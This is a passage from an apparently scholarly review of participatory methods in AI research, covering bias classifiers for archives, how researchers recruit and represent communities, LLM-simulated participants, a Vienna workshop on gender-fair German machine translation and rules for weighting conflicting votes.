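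*Evaluation.* Technical researchers usually judge a classifier by how well its output matches labels people have already applied. On that measure, the best Edinburgh classifiers scored 0.84 out of 1 for stereotypes and 0.68 for omissions. The workshop participants received a chart of correct, missed and extra labels for a related classifier, and nobody asked about it. One archivist suggested testing the classifiers on collections the staff knew well, to see whether they found the biases the staff expected. Even then, the staff might not agree on the result. When one set of slides had high counts of biased descriptions, one participant suspected a fault in the data, while another thought the counts unsurprising for images collected at the height of the British Empire.

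The archivists' silence about one chart in a 40-minute session suggests that researchers should ask what people want from a system before choosing how to score it. The archivists may still care about errors, since they would have to check every false alarm themselves. Petti and colleagues recommend this too, and suggest combining automatic scores with human judgement. Caselli and colleagues hold that text is a means to an end, so a system's output should help people do something. Katie's software sorted workers' comments by sentiment but gave only overall results that she could not explain, and the unions learnt nothing specific from it.

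Participatory research asks researchers to plan for a system's upkeep after the paper comes out, when academic projects often end. Caselli and colleagues regard design as a process that continues while people use a system, and they want researchers to plan from the start for a community to adapt it. People also need a way to report faults that suits their circumstances; an online tool for programmers, for example, would be useless in a village with a poor connection. Petti and colleagues ask for a source of funding, a technical team and training for local people who want to take over, though they recognise that users may not want the job.

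A classifier also needs upkeep because the judgements about language it was trained on will go out of date. Edinburgh staff pointed out that "queer" has become less offensive over time and "mistress" more so, and one asked what to do when today's descriptions cause offence in twenty years. The Edinburgh researchers had less reason to plan for this because they built their models, which they compared to sandcastles, mainly to get people talking.

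### Refusal, and deciding not to build

All three guides allow for a project that produces no system, but they differ on who decides. Havens and colleagues tell the researcher to weigh harms against benefits, and a researcher with a thesis to finish may conclude that the benefits outweigh the harms. Caselli and colleagues say that researchers must accept a community's refusal to collaborate, even if it interrupts development. They add that consent means little unless people understand what they are agreeing to. Researchers should avoid unfamiliar jargon without assuming that people know nothing about technology.

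Petti and colleagues want stakeholders to decide jointly whether to build anything, for example by voting or reaching a consensus. Their "stakeholders" include governments and funders, so the people most affected could be outvoted. Their roadmap also places the decision after the planning stage, when researchers may already have raised money and obtained ethical approval. By then, it is harder for a researcher to report that the community would rather not have the software.

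### What an outsider could check

Meeting some of these demands leaves evidence that a reviewer, funder or community member could inspect. Other demands depend on attitudes, or have no point at which anyone could say the researchers had met them.

| Part of the work | Possible to check | Hard to check | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of problem | A list of the five stakeholder groups, with the people left out | Whether the research began from minoritized people's perspective | Havens and colleagues |
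| Data | A written agreement on ownership, made before development | Whether researchers treated the community as equal partners | Petti and colleagues |
| Evaluation | Whether people judged the system alongside automatic scores | Whether the measures reflect the community's values | Petti and colleagues |
| Upkeep | A way to report faults that works where people live | Whether researchers "never stop designing" | Caselli and colleagues |
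| Refusal | A record of the joint decision to build or not | Whether "no" was a real option | Petti and colleagues |

Caselli and colleagues would object to using the whole table as a checklist. They argue that no checklist can suit every community, because what counts as respectful or useful depends on the setting. Researchers might also complete the paperwork and change nothing else. For example, a company could sign an agreement with the forum's members that gives it permanent rights to their messages, and the agreement would pass a check that required only a signature.

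Documents are still useful when they record what is missing. Havens and colleagues published a list of unfinished tasks in 2020, so readers can see that they meant to speak to the archive's visitors and can check whether the later work included them. All ten participants in the 2025 workshop were staff. When the researchers asked what to share with visitors, one participant replied that it would be useful to speak to users.

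## Who takes part, and who speaks for a group?

Researchers first have to find people affected by a system who are willing to talk to them. In *RelAItionship Building*, Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025) examined how 37 AI projects had done this and interviewed five researchers about their own attempts. They chose the projects for variety, so their counts show the range of practices better than how common each one is across the field.

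### How researchers find people

The projects mostly recruited people who would use the system (24 projects) or people who supplied or labelled its data (23). Only 14 recruited people the system would help make decisions about. If a project on the invented forum followed this pattern, it would be more likely to hear from moderators and annotators than from members whose messages the filter hides.

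Researchers made the first approach in 24 projects, and participants did in five. The most common recruitment route, in 22 projects, was through organisations such as charities, universities and employers. Researchers in 17 projects used media or online platforms, including radio, posters and loudspeaker announcements. Ten projects used personal contacts, and six used events such as conferences and village meetings. Researchers usually also decide who takes part. Project leaders did so in 74 of the 80 projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed.

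Personal contacts probably matter more than these figures suggest. All five interviewees relied heavily on them, although papers in the field are often vague about them. Kim and colleagues found their interviewees similarly, by writing to ten researchers they already knew of, and they acknowledge the resulting bias.

Researchers can instead contact strangers. One interviewee described a colleague who emailed dozens of local non-profits and gained no partners. Another said that an unknown organisation offering money can come across as "weird marketing research", but made cold calls anyway, because researchers who stay among their own contacts keep hearing from people with the same interests. The interviewees advised callers to show earlier work, mention payment and explain what the group could contribute that nobody else could. A third interviewee regretted leaving out one group. Including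 it might have added years to the study because of ethics approval and other formalities, but in hindsight the interviewee thought even a small, biased sample would have been better than none.

For 20 of the 37 projects, the published account did not explain how the researchers had recruited at least one of the groups involved, so readers could not repeat that recruitment or work out whom it had missed. Kim and colleagues want researchers to record which relationships led to a partnership, how those relationships began and where the funding came from. Better records would help readers judge a project, but would only partly help them copy it, because they cannot reproduce relationships that took other researchers years to build.

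### Open calls, partners and insiders

An open call is the cheapest way to reach individuals, and it lets people take part whom no organisation would have nominated. It misses anyone who does not see the notice or cannot read it. Hirmer, Leonard and colleagues (2021) point out in *Building Representative Corpora from Illiterate Communities* that the usual ways of collecting language data assume that speakers can read and have internet access, which excludes many people in rural parts of low-income countries. Mobile phone surveys may reach only the wealthier members of a community.

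Researchers who travel to meet people can still miss part of the group if they go where it is easiest to work. Uganda hosts refugees in 13 settlements, and collecting data may be easier in the older ones, but people who have lived there for years have different needs from new arrivals. Some communities also keep disabled members out of sight. On the forum, a notice at the top of the page would not reach people who had already left because of the abuse, who may have been hurt most.

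A partner organisation can offer contacts and trust that researchers would need years to build. But the project takes up its staff's time, and they reach the people they already know. Harrington, Erete and Piper (2019), in *Deconstructing Community-Based Collaborative Design*, describe two Chicago workshops meant to find out what kept lower-income Black and Latino residents from having a say in the city's use of technology. The researchers spent several months with community leaders beforehand, and local partners then recruited 55 people. Of the 37 who filled in a survey, 25 identified as Black, one identified as Latino, and eight did not answer that question. All but a few respondents had some college education, and their average household income was between $60,000 and $69,000. The partners seem to have reached better-off residents more easily than the ones the researchers had in mind,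 although the 18 people who skipped the survey may have differed.

Team members who belong to the group know where to find participants and what not to ask them, but they tend to recruit people like themselves. *Towards participatory speech dataset curation* (2026) plans a collection of queer people's speech, for which Queer in AI, a network of queer AI researchers, would be an obvious place to recruit. The paper warns that the network's members come mainly from richer countries and mostly speak English, so it suggests approaching queer groups in other parts of the world as well.

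Sharing a group's identity also wins a researcher only part of its trust. Harrington and colleagues ran a second series of workshops, on health, at a housing centre for older people on low incomes in a mostly Black neighbourhood of Chicago. Participants said they wanted to support the lead researcher as a young Black woman in higher education, but residents still doubted that academics of any race understood daily life in the neighbourhood, and suspected academics of working for their own benefit. Insiders may also face personal demands beyond the research. In the workshops on city technology, residents came to expect the lead researcher to give campus tours, speak at a church and help at an understaffed food pantry.

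### Who can answer for a group

Once researchers have made contact with a group, they may meet several people who could claim to speak for it, and these people can give very different answers. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) note in *Large language models that replace human participants* that autistic people have asked for accommodation and less stigma, while relatives and carers speaking on their behalf may press for medical treatment. Researchers who consulted only the carers could try to solve a problem that autistic people do not think they have.

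The director of the disabled people's association might want a strict filter on the forum, partly because a visible success would please the association's donors. A support worker who sees members on their worst days might want one too, while a member who spends every evening there might care more about keeping the jokes. All three could be sincere, and each knows something the others do not. For example, the director knows which demands the company has already turned down, and the support worker has met people who would never come to a workshop. The researchers can use all of this if they record who said what and in which role, but they would be wrong to present the director's answer as the view of disabled members.

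A professional who knows a group well can still misjudge it, as happened in the health workshops in Chicago. Harrington and colleagues planned the activities with the centre's resident service coordinator, choosing ones similar to the crafts and games residents already enjoyed there. But during brainstorming, many participants found the markers and coloured pencils belittling, and one compared the task to something for fifth graders. They had come to discuss serious problems, and materials that were fine for a craft session seemed condescending coming from a university.

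The setting also limited what residents would say. Some were afraid to complain about problems like mould in the carpets, in case the management refused to renew their leases. At first, they thought the researchers were allied with outside agencies or even the management. This problem is common with *gatekeepers*, the people or organisations that control access to a group. They can influence which members a researcher meets and how freely those members speak, even without meaning to. Bypassing gatekeepers is not always better, because a good one protects members from researchers who would waste their time or expose them to harm.

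One remedy is to study how an organisation forms its views. *Terms of Care* (2026), a study of data governance with three disability organisations, proposes that future researchers observe how such organisations make decisions and also involve more of the wider community. It cautions that histories of harm may differ between disabilities. A deaf people's organisation and an autistic people's organisation might therefore want quite different rules for the same data.

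Calling a group a "community" can hide disagreements like these, and so can holding a meeting. In the workshops on city technology, audio recordings showed that residents told one another more detailed personal stories in private than they told the whole table. They were also reluctant to discuss the causes of local problems when this might implicate people they knew. People may tell the whole group only what they can safely say there. Hirmer and colleagues therefore advise researchers to find out about local conflicts in advance and to compose groups so that powerful members do not silence the rest. On the forum, researchers could also take comments privately and report any disagreement within the group.

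### When someone or something stands in

Many projects avoid these difficulties by having other people stand in for those affected. Delgado and colleagues, who reviewed papers and interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners, call this proxy participation. In one project, educators played children to help design a robot's behaviour. In another, actors trained to play patients helped researchers explore what carers might need from a health chatbot. One interviewee described using colleagues at a technology company to represent their own demographic groups, but admitted that such employees might be unusual members of those groups.

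Designers can become proxies as well. In several projects, user experience designers met the participants and passed on what they learned to the engineers building the model. They helped participants understand the technology and sometimes restrained engineers who expected too much of it. But one interviewee on the technical side said that the designers talked to participants a lot while "I hardly got to talk to them at all". The designers' priorities could then affect which comments reached the engineers. If a forum member objected to having any filter, a designer whose job was to improve the filter might well leave out that objection.

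Other teams train a model on people's choices and let it vote on their behalf. Participants compare pairs of options, such as two places that could receive a donation, and the model learns to predict which they would prefer. One interviewee defended this as practical, because people cannot vote a hundred times a day on decisions that volunteers have to make within a minute or so. But participants changed their minds during the exercise. Someone might start by favouring nearby places, then begin to wonder about poverty and income elsewhere. A model trained on the early answers would keep voting for a view that person had given up. This kind of model is still the easiest of these proxies to defend, because the people it votes for trained it themselves, but they need to be able to inspect its votes and retrain it.

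### Simulated participants

Developers can now ask a language model to answer as if it were a member of the group, without contacting any actual members. The simplest method is to give the model a *persona*, a short description such as "a Black Republican woman". *Whose Personae?* (2025) reviewed 63 papers that used personas and found that the personas poorly reflected real populations and the ways people use these systems.

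In *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026) tested whether models take account of more than one characteristic at a time. They compared simulated answers from eight models with real answers to 15 large American surveys. A model makes one set of typical mistakes when simulating Black people and another when simulating Republicans. If it used both characteristics to simulate Black Republicans, its mistakes should resemble the two sets added together. In 75–82% of comparisons, they looked more like one set alone. Random variation explains some of this, so the researchers calculated what to expect from GPT-4o-mini, their main test case. Its actual figure was 78%, compared with an expected 40% if it combined both characteristics perfectly and 84% if it always ignored one.

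GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, the newest models tested, did no better at combining characteristics, although GPT-5.5 made considerably smaller errors overall. The models tended to drop race and religion, the characteristics that made the most difference to real people's answers. Real groups became more distinctive as the researchers added characteristics, while the simulated ones barely changed. The simulations were about equally poor for rare and common combinations. Rare ones, such as Republican atheists, had seemed to fare worst until the researchers corrected for how few real people had given answers to compare them with. The surveys were multiple-choice and date from 2017 to 2021, and disability was not among the characteristics, so the result may not carry over exactly to the forum.

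In free-text answers, a model speaking as a member of a group can sound like an outsider imitating that group. Wang and colleagues compared four models from 2023 with 3,200 people, some of whom answered as themselves while others imitated a group they did not belong to. When a model answered as someone with impaired vision, it often sounded more like the imitators than like people with impaired vision. Asked about immigration in that role, GPT-4 mentioned not being able to see images of crowds at the border. The researchers attribute the problem to the training text, in which people who mention a group may well be outsiders. Newer models may be less crude, though Wang and colleagues expected the problem to persist in models trained the same way. They did not find it when models labelled texts for offensiveness and similar qualities, but they tested that task only for race and gender.

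Simulations work better when a model has a lot of information about a particular person. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 used the interviews and other survey answers to predict how each person had answered further questions. It was right 72.8% of the time, while the participants matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time when they retook the survey two weeks later. With only demographic facts, the model was right 60.4% of the time, barely better than always guessing the most common answer. The richer information also roughly halved most of the measured statistical distortions, such as too little variety in the answers, but did not remove them.

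*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports less encouraging results for simulations of real individuals. The simulations' answers had an average correlation of only 0.20 with the answers of the people they represented, where 1 would be a perfect match. They were only modestly more accurate than answers from a model without the personal information. Correlation and accuracy are different measures, so the two studies' results may conflict less than they appear to.

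Even with the better result, researchers still have to recruit people, because each simulation by Park and colleagues required an interview with a real person. The result also concerns questions the researchers already knew they wanted to ask. The archivists in Edinburgh were useful because they raised omissions, which the researchers had not known were so important. None of these studies shows that a simulated archivist would have done the same.

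If participation is meant to give people a say, even a perfect simulation of a group's members cannot replace them, because it gives them no control. *The illusion of artificial inclusion* (2024) argues that participants should help set the agenda, influence development and be able to seek redress or resist. A company could ignore everything simulated members said without facing any complaint from them.

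Researchers can use simulation more modestly, to prepare for meeting people. In *Inspectable LLM-Simulated Participants for Qualitative Interview Rehearsal* (2026), 21 qualitative researchers practised their interviews on simulated participants. This helped them spot assumptions, write follow-up questions and reconsider whom to recruit, but they worried that a simulated participant could hide a question's weakness and that model-generated themes would influence how they interpreted real interviews. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies* (2026) likewise recommends simulations for refining a study's design, after finding that models both invented and erased differences between age and gender groups. Subjects such as trauma call for more caution, even in rehearsal. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025) warns that simulating responses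 to trauma without survivors' input can trivialise what they went through.

### When people decline

People often have good reasons to turn researchers away. At the Chicago housing centre, one participant remembered Northwestern University using Black people in studies when they could not get medical help there. This was after the Tuskegee study, in which researchers deceived Black men into believing that they were receiving treatment for syphilis. Residents also described what Harrington and colleagues call "research abandonment", when a team collects its data and never contacts the participants again. Hirmer and colleagues note that unethical data collection makes people less willing to take part in later research, so people may refuse a careful team because of how an earlier one behaved.

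Well-paid professionals can be just as wary. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) describes radiation oncologists, many of whom saw AI as a colonising force and the researchers as its emissaries. The team spent months advising them on AI projects without expecting anything in return, and eventually worked with 42 hospital professionals. Harrington's team also spent months volunteering at the housing centre, handing out food and going to meetings. Such help lets people judge researchers by their conduct, but it could also make them feel they owe the researchers a favour, so it should come without conditions.

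Other people decline because they are busy or have more urgent priorities, and researchers cannot tell the reason from an unanswered email. Kim and colleagues recommend that researchers document refusals, failed approaches and non-responses, since these can show which groups are missing from AI research and why. One of their interviewees thought learning what went wrong was almost more useful than learning what went right. The record should not identify people who wanted nothing to do with the project, and researchers should respect a refusal whether or not the person explains it.

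People who refuse to take part are usually still affected by the system. If the disabled members' association declines to work on the filter, the filter may still hide its members' messages. The company would still owe them an explanation of how the filter works, a way to complain and a chance to join later. Researchers should also report back to the wider group, including those who stayed away. After the workshops on city technology, Harrington and colleagues gave residents a flyer, a white paper and a presentation of the results. The lead researcher also successfully pushed for an annual grant for small community-led non-profits.

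The company should also not replace the association with a proxy and proceed as if the association had agreed. In *'Simulacrum of Stories'* (2024), qualitative researchers feared that replacing people with language models would deepen distrust in communities that researchers had already exploited. Simulating people who have refused would be worse, because it would attribute statements to them after they had chosen not to speak.

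## How does a joint workshop run? The case of gender-fair translation

The PAR project by Gromann and colleagues is a good example of how a joint workshop runs, because the organisers described nearly every session. From 15 to 17 September 2021, ten researchers from four Austrian universities ran a workshop in Vienna with translators, machine translation experts, and queer and non-binary people. (Non-binary people have a gender other than simply male or female.) The topic was how a program should translate into German when it does not know someone's gender, or when that person is non-binary.

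### The problem with German

An English writer can easily mention an employee without indicating their gender. This is harder in German, because most nouns for people are masculine or feminine, and articles and pronouns have to match. One workshop example was a sentence about an employee who will not do a good job "if they don't have the right training". Google Translate and DeepL both translated the employee as *ein Mitarbeiter*, a male employee, and "they" as *er*, "he". For "Did someone leave their books here?", both gave *seine Bücher*, "his books".

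German speakers have traditionally used masculine forms for mixed groups and for people whose gender they don't know. *Es geht um Respekt, nicht um Technologie* ("It's about respect, not technology"), the same team's German account (Burtscher, Spiel and colleagues, 2022), cites studies suggesting that these forms make readers think of men. Translation programs learn this usage from existing texts. Their output then appears online, where developers collect it to train later programs. Programs may also mistake a non-binary person's "they" for a plural or *misgender* the person, which means referring to them by the wrong gender.

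Writers can avoid the masculine with *gender-inclusive* language, which makes all genders visible, or *gender-neutral* language, which leaves gender out. Gromann and colleagues call both "gender-fair". Each has several versions, shown here for the word "reader".

| Approach | German form | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional masculine | Leser | One form for men and, by convention, for everyone |
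| Inclusive, gender star | Leser\*in | The asterisk stands for genders other than male and female |
| Inclusive, SYLVAIN system | Lesernin | A fourth grammatical gender, with its own pronoun, *nin* |
| Neutral, rewording | Lesende | Literally "those reading" |
| Neutral, *-ens* ending | Lesens | The ending comes from the middle of *Mensch*, "human being" |

The researchers had already started trying to build a gender-fair translation system, but they had no suitable training texts and did not know enough to choose one of these forms. Other researchers could not help much. *Gender-Fair (Machine) Translation* (2023), a survey of the field by two of the organisers, Lardelli and Gromann, found growing agreement that systems should go beyond male and female, but hardly any systems that did.

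### Who came, and how they prepared

The organisers wanted ten people from each of the three groups, but 21 came in total: ten translators, six machine translation experts, and five queer and non-binary people. Several belonged to more than one group, such as translators who were also queer. Gromann and colleagues were grateful for this turnout during the pandemic, since participants had to take three days off work. All the participants and organisers were white, and Burtscher and colleagues accept that their findings reflect how majority societies in central Europe understand gender.

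The organising team included queer and non-binary people, translators and machine translation researchers. Its members invited people they knew and advertised through activist newsletters, online groups and professional notices. Gromann and colleagues think people accepted partly because they trusted someone on the team. As facilitators, these team members also helped plan activities that each group would find acceptable, and were ready to step in if a discussion stalled or became hostile.

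Everyone received a handout in advance that explained the main gender-fair forms and suggested further reading. People could learn at their own pace, and the workshop could begin with discussion instead of a lecture. The handout probably helped the machine translation experts more than the queer participants, who were likely to know much of it already.

### From problems to strategies

On arrival, participants could wear coloured stickers showing their group and pronouns. The organisers then asked them to stand in different parts of the room according to how they had travelled, how much they knew about gender-fair language and how much experience they had with machine translation. Participants soon began suggesting questions of their own.

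In the first working session, people from all three backgrounds discussed problems in mixed groups of three or four. They looked at sample texts and machine translations, some of which misgendered non-binary people. The organisers warned everyone about these and let people skip them, because such errors can bring back painful experiences. The groups agreed that it would be best to ask each person how they want to be referred to, but a program translating a text cannot do that. They also thought that changing a few word endings would achieve little if the text still relied on stereotypes. The machine translation experts saw the shortage of gender-fair training texts as the greatest obstacle.

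Next, in the utopia phase, each group met separately to imagine an ideal future, whether or not it was possible. People with several roles chose which group to join. The organisers supplied craft materials, and the machine translation experts built a Lego unicorn called "Leonda, the Gender Avenger". Translators and machine translation experts both wanted standards, though with some flexibility. Translators hoped a standard would persuade clients and readers, and the experts hoped regular patterns would be easier for a program to learn. The queer and non-binary participants wanted respect, sensitivity and "just to be able to exist". They did not want a uniform solution, because people describe themselves differently and their preferences change.

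The second day began with a hands-on exercise in which mixed groups rewrote descriptions of characters such as Peter Pan and the Little Mermaid. Most groups dropped all pronouns and repeated the character's name, which made the sentences clumsy. *Workshop Genderfaire Sprache und Sprachtechnologie* (Bühn, Burtscher and colleagues, 2021) reports that most groups still found the task easier than they had expected. Experienced users of gender-fair German found it easier to write a new text than to convert an old one, where they could overlook words like *Meerjungfrau* ("mermaid"). One solution was *Meerwesen* ("sea being"). A translation program would have the same difficulty, since *Meerjungfrau* has no obvious masculine or feminine ending to search for.

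*Strategies and feasibility.* Mixed groups then collected ideas for reaching their utopias, again without regard to practicality. They suggested flexible guidelines, a program that rewrites ordinary German as gender-fair German, and a new profession of editors who would prepare texts for machine translation and correct the results. They then discussed which ideas would work socially and technically. The organisers kept the two steps apart, which gave people without technical training a chance to make proposals before an expert could rule them out.

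On the last day, participants discussed what each group needed from the others. Translators asked for a cheat sheet and for official guidelines they could show to clients. The machine translation experts wanted texts to train on. The queer and non-binary participants wanted gender-fair translations and active support from the other two groups. Everyone then drew up a joint summary, and the workshop closed with a public panel discussion that evening.

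### Separate groups, mixed groups and shared notes

Gromann and colleagues recommend alternating between the two kinds of group, and discussing ideas within each group before exchanging them. In the utopia session, for example, if the five queer and non-binary participants had discussed their hopes only in mixed groups, the more numerous translators might have talked them into accepting a standard before they had worked out that they didn't want one. But it was in a mixed group that they learned from machine translation experts that the asterisk, which many of them preferred, already has a function in some technical languages, where it can, for instance, turn the text around it into italics.

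Gromann and colleagues advise taking notes live during the end-of-day summaries and projecting them on a screen, so that participants can correct mistakes immediately. The organisers also circulate the final summary for people to check and add to. Both practices limit the researchers' control over what counts as a finding. If a note-taker writes that "the group supported a standard", someone can object while everyone still remembers the discussion. People who are reluctant to disagree in front of a room can respond to the circulated summary instead.

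According to Burtscher and colleagues, the organisers joined the small-group discussions in their various roles. Gromann and colleagues now recommend that one team member observe each group without taking part, which would make it easier to tell whose ideas the results represent.

### An even split

The organisers asked participants whether they generally preferred inclusive or neutral language, and the twenty votes were evenly split. Another poll on specific forms also produced no clear favourite, although very few people wanted to use the English "they/them" in German.

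When three mixed groups each had to settle on a strategy, they made three different choices:

- One group proposed a model with several stages. Writers would begin by including women, then use a sign such as the gender star to include non-binary people, and finally move to neutral forms that do not reveal anyone's gender.
- Another chose the *-ens* ending, which needs no special characters and is easy to pronounce. Critics pointed out that *Lesens* looks like a German genitive and is the same in the singular and plural.
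- The remaining group chose the SYLVAIN system because it preserves information and gives translators a direct equivalent for non-binary forms in English. But "they" in English often refers to someone whose gender is simply unknown, and translating it as *nin* could wrongly assign that person the new gender.

Participants responded to the tied vote by suggesting a hybrid of inclusive and neutral language. Gromann and colleagues warn that even a hybrid might reveal someone's gender against their will.

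The vote is weak evidence of what the affected group wanted. The published results do not separate the votes by group, and the five queer and non-binary participants could have cast at most a quarter of the votes. The vote mattered mainly because it made it hard for the researchers to claim that participants had endorsed any one form.

The researchers concluded that they should stop looking for a single correct output. A machine translation system normally gives one translation for each source text, but participants wanted a system that lets users choose a gender-fair form and suggests one suited to the context. As one participant put it, "one size fails all". The idea of letting users choose had already come up in the first session. The later sessions gave the researchers reasons to take it seriously and criteria for comparing the forms, such as readability and ease of pronunciation.

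This outcome was closer to what the queer and non-binary participants wanted than to the standard the other groups had asked for, which suggests that the queer and non-binary participants had influence out of proportion to their numbers. But a system with options lets the user choose, and the user may not be the person the text describes. If a company translates a profile of a non-binary employee, the user might select the gender star when the employee prefers *-ens*. Developers also have to decide what the system does when the user selects nothing. Many people never change default settings, so that decision could affect more translations than all the options together.

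### How much of the cycle fits into three days

A three-day event can cover the early part of a PAR cycle. Participants got to know one another, worked towards a shared understanding of the problem, analysed examples and planned what to do next. The rewriting exercise was itself a small cycle, in which people tried out the forms and then discussed what had gone wrong. But the researchers had chosen the topic before the other participants joined, and the workshop did not produce a changed translation system to test. A full cycle would have required building something, letting people use it and meeting again to discuss the results.

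The small number of queer and non-binary participants also affected how people experienced the work. Burtscher and colleagues report that the atmosphere was respectful, but that some marginalised participants still had to repeatedly explain and defend why they deserved respect in language. Translators and machine translation experts worried that people would attack them for getting something wrong, and the queer and non-binary participants reassured them. The 21 participants worked in groups of three or four, with too few queer and non-binary people to put two in every mixed group, so some of them probably had to do this explaining and reassuring alone in their group. Burtscher and colleagues suspect that other queer and non-binary people stayed away to avoid having to do it.

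They do not know why so few came, but besides this kind of emotional work, they mention as possible reasons mistrust of the organisers, money and the fear of serving as tokens. They think a longer preparation period would have helped build trust. They also recommend giving marginalised experts protected spaces of their own, outside such broad collaborations. I would add a minimum number of people from the affected group for each mixed group. If only five can come, the organisers could form two larger mixed groups instead of six small ones, so nobody has to represent the whole affected group alone.

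A comparison with a much less demanding method shows what the three-day workshop achieved. In *A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications*, Sitaram, de Wynter and colleagues (2025) call their work participatory design, but by the definitions of Delgado and colleagues it was consultation. Sitaram and colleagues asked ten native speakers of each of 42 languages and dialects to rate and comment on a style guide for inclusive writing. Only 2% of the respondents were non-binary. The researchers then rewrote the guidance as instructions for GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, and had the model summarise invented meetings.

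Native speakers judged the summaries in 27 of the languages. With the instructions, summaries that assumed someone's gender without evidence fell from 70% to 24%, and those with outright gender mistakes fell from 26% to 14%. The Vienna workshop produced no comparable improvement, because nobody there built a system. But the German speakers in the survey disagreed about the asterisk and had no way to discuss it there. Some supported it, and others objected that the official spelling council had not accepted it. The researchers settled the matter themselves by telling the model to use the asterisk sparingly, and only if the user had already done so. The model would therefore not use it for a non-binary employee whose colleagues never do. In Vienna, a non-binary participant could have pointed that out before anyone wrote the rule.

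### After the workshop

The participants had many plans, including a browser plug-in that suggests gender-fair wording, a children's book about Leonda, and studies of how easy each form is to read. The organisers set up a mailing list for anyone who wanted to stay in touch. The project's website, GenderFairMT, announced an online hackathon for October 2021, in which teams would correct biased translations. It later announced a recording of the panel, a podcast and a conference talk. Gromann and colleagues report that work on readability and on collecting gender-fair texts had begun by 2023.

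Later studies by members of the team relied less on joint work. In *Building Bridges*, Lardelli, Attanasio and Lauscher (2024) cited the workshop on the importance of hearing from affected people, and started from an online dictionary of gender-fair German words to which volunteers contribute. One researcher then selected and added the forms for 115 nouns and judged the translations. The study therefore used a community's knowledge without giving its members a say in the research. When the eight tested systems translated single words in the singular, they used masculine forms 93–96% of the time and gender-fair forms at most 2% of the time. The two systems with the fewest masculine translations still used masculine forms 85% of the time when the words appeared in longer passages.

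Translators had asked the workshop for tools that would make gender-fair work easier. Lardelli tested how useful machine translation already was in *Faster, but not less demanding* (2025). Twelve language professionals either translated English texts about non-binary people into German or corrected machine translations of them, using neutral rewording, gender signs and a new gender system in turn. Correcting was usually faster, but the participants found both tasks demanding.

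*Glitter* (Pranav, Hackenbuchner and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from November 2025, comes closer to the workshop's idea that a text can have several correct translations. Professionals translated each English passage three times, once with neutral rewording, once with the gender star and once with *-ens* forms. Leading language models of the time still defaulted to the masculine and failed to produce gender-fair forms even when the researchers asked for them. Models have improved a great deal since then, so newer ones may do better. If they do not, a menu of options would be of little use, because the program could not produce the form the user selected.

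Choosing a gender-fair form also may not fix the rest of the text, which could begin with *Leser\*innen* and then describe only men. *Adapting Psycholinguistic Research for LLMs* (2025) tested how a German language model continued sentences containing different forms. Gender-fair forms made feminine and neutral continuations more likely, but masculine ones were still much more likely overall.

Developers outside the project have also been working on giving users a choice. The proceedings of GITT's *4th Workshop on Gender-Inclusive Translation Technologies* (2026), a meeting of researchers and companies, include Michal Měchura's plans for Fairslator. This plug-in finds ambiguous references to people in a text, asks the user to clarify them and rewrites the translation to match. Měchura started it in 2022 as a personal project, and the University of Vienna now supports its redevelopment as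 open-source software. Google, Microsoft, DeepL, Amazon and Apple have introduced features for rewriting translations in a different gender or form of address. These tools make part of what the participants wanted more practical, but there is no evidence that their workshop led to them.

Katta Spiel, one of the workshop's organisers, has since questioned how much such tools can achieve. In a keynote at the same meeting in June 2026, Spiel argued that concepts like gender keep changing in ways that rigid machines cannot match, and asked researchers to reconsider the goals of their technical fixes.

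## How are conflicting views weighed?

The researchers in Vienna could respond to a split vote by planning a system with several options, but many decisions allow only one outcome. A forum either shows a message or hides it, and a charity can send a carload of bread to only one food pantry. When people disagree about such a decision, someone has to settle how much each person's view counts.

Havens and colleagues tell researchers to begin from the perspective of minoritized people and also to give every group's insights equal weight. These instructions seem to conflict. On the invented forum, the first would give disabled members priority, while the second would give their insights no more weight than the company's.

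While researchers are still gathering information, they can start with disabled members and also give everyone's answers equal weight. Starting with disabled members affects which questions researchers ask. They will ask why the filter hides friendly messages, whereas the company might only have asked how to shorten the moderators' queue. They should then take the moderators' answers as seriously as the members', since moderators may know, for example, that a handful of accounts cause most of the complaints.

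Researchers can also include different insights without rejecting any of them. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, a 2026 study of an algorithmic system called Avola, six participants each drew a map of the system and its oversight. The researchers merged the maps into one that still showed the participants' different concerns. Staff from civil society organisations, for instance, wanted to know whether Avola's incident reports only logged errors or also contained caseworkers' assessments of individual citizens.

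Decisions are harder, and Havens and colleagues give no rule for making them. Giving insights equal weight does not imply giving each group an equal vote. If each of their five stakeholder groups had one vote, the people described in a dataset could lose four to one on a question that only they had thought to ask. An insight can also matter more for one decision than for another. A machine translation expert is the best judge of whether an asterisk will corrupt a file, but not of whether a pronoun is insulting. A project therefore needs to justify its voting rule separately, based on who will bear the consequences and what each group knows.

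### A worked example with invented votes

Suppose the Vienna participants had voted on whether translation programs should use a single standard form. The group sizes are real, but the votes are invented. Eight of the ten translators are in favour, as are four of the six machine translation experts and one of the five queer and non-binary participants. The proposal needs more than half of the weighted vote, and for now each person belongs to only one group.

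| Rule | Translators' share of the vote | Experts' share | Queer and non-binary participants' share | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per person | 48% | 29% | 24% | 62% |
| Equal weight per group | 33% | 33% | 33% | 56% |
| Half the weight to the affected group | 25% | 25% | 50% | 47% |

With one vote per person, 13 of 21 people are in favour and the proposal passes. It also passes if each group has equal weight, because the average of 80%, 67% and 20% is about 56%. It fails if the affected group, with 20% in favour, holds half the weight. If the other two groups split the remaining weight equally, the proposal fails once the affected group's share exceeds about 44%.

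One vote per person treats individuals alike, but makes the result depend on who could spare three days during a pandemic. Equal weight per group corrects for this, since three groups of the same size would also have produced 56% if each had divided in the same proportions. Giving the affected group half the weight recognises that pronouns affect non-binary people's daily lives, but only translators' work. However, it also gives each of five unelected people four times as much say as a translator, so one more vote in favour among them would raise the total from 47% to 57%.

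Weighted voting is harder still when someone belongs to both groups. Suppose one of the translators who voted in favour is also non-binary. If the organisers count this person only in the affected group, support under the half-weight rule rises to 53% and the proposal passes. Counting them in both groups also gives 53%, but lets one person vote twice. Splitting their vote between the groups gives 50.04%.

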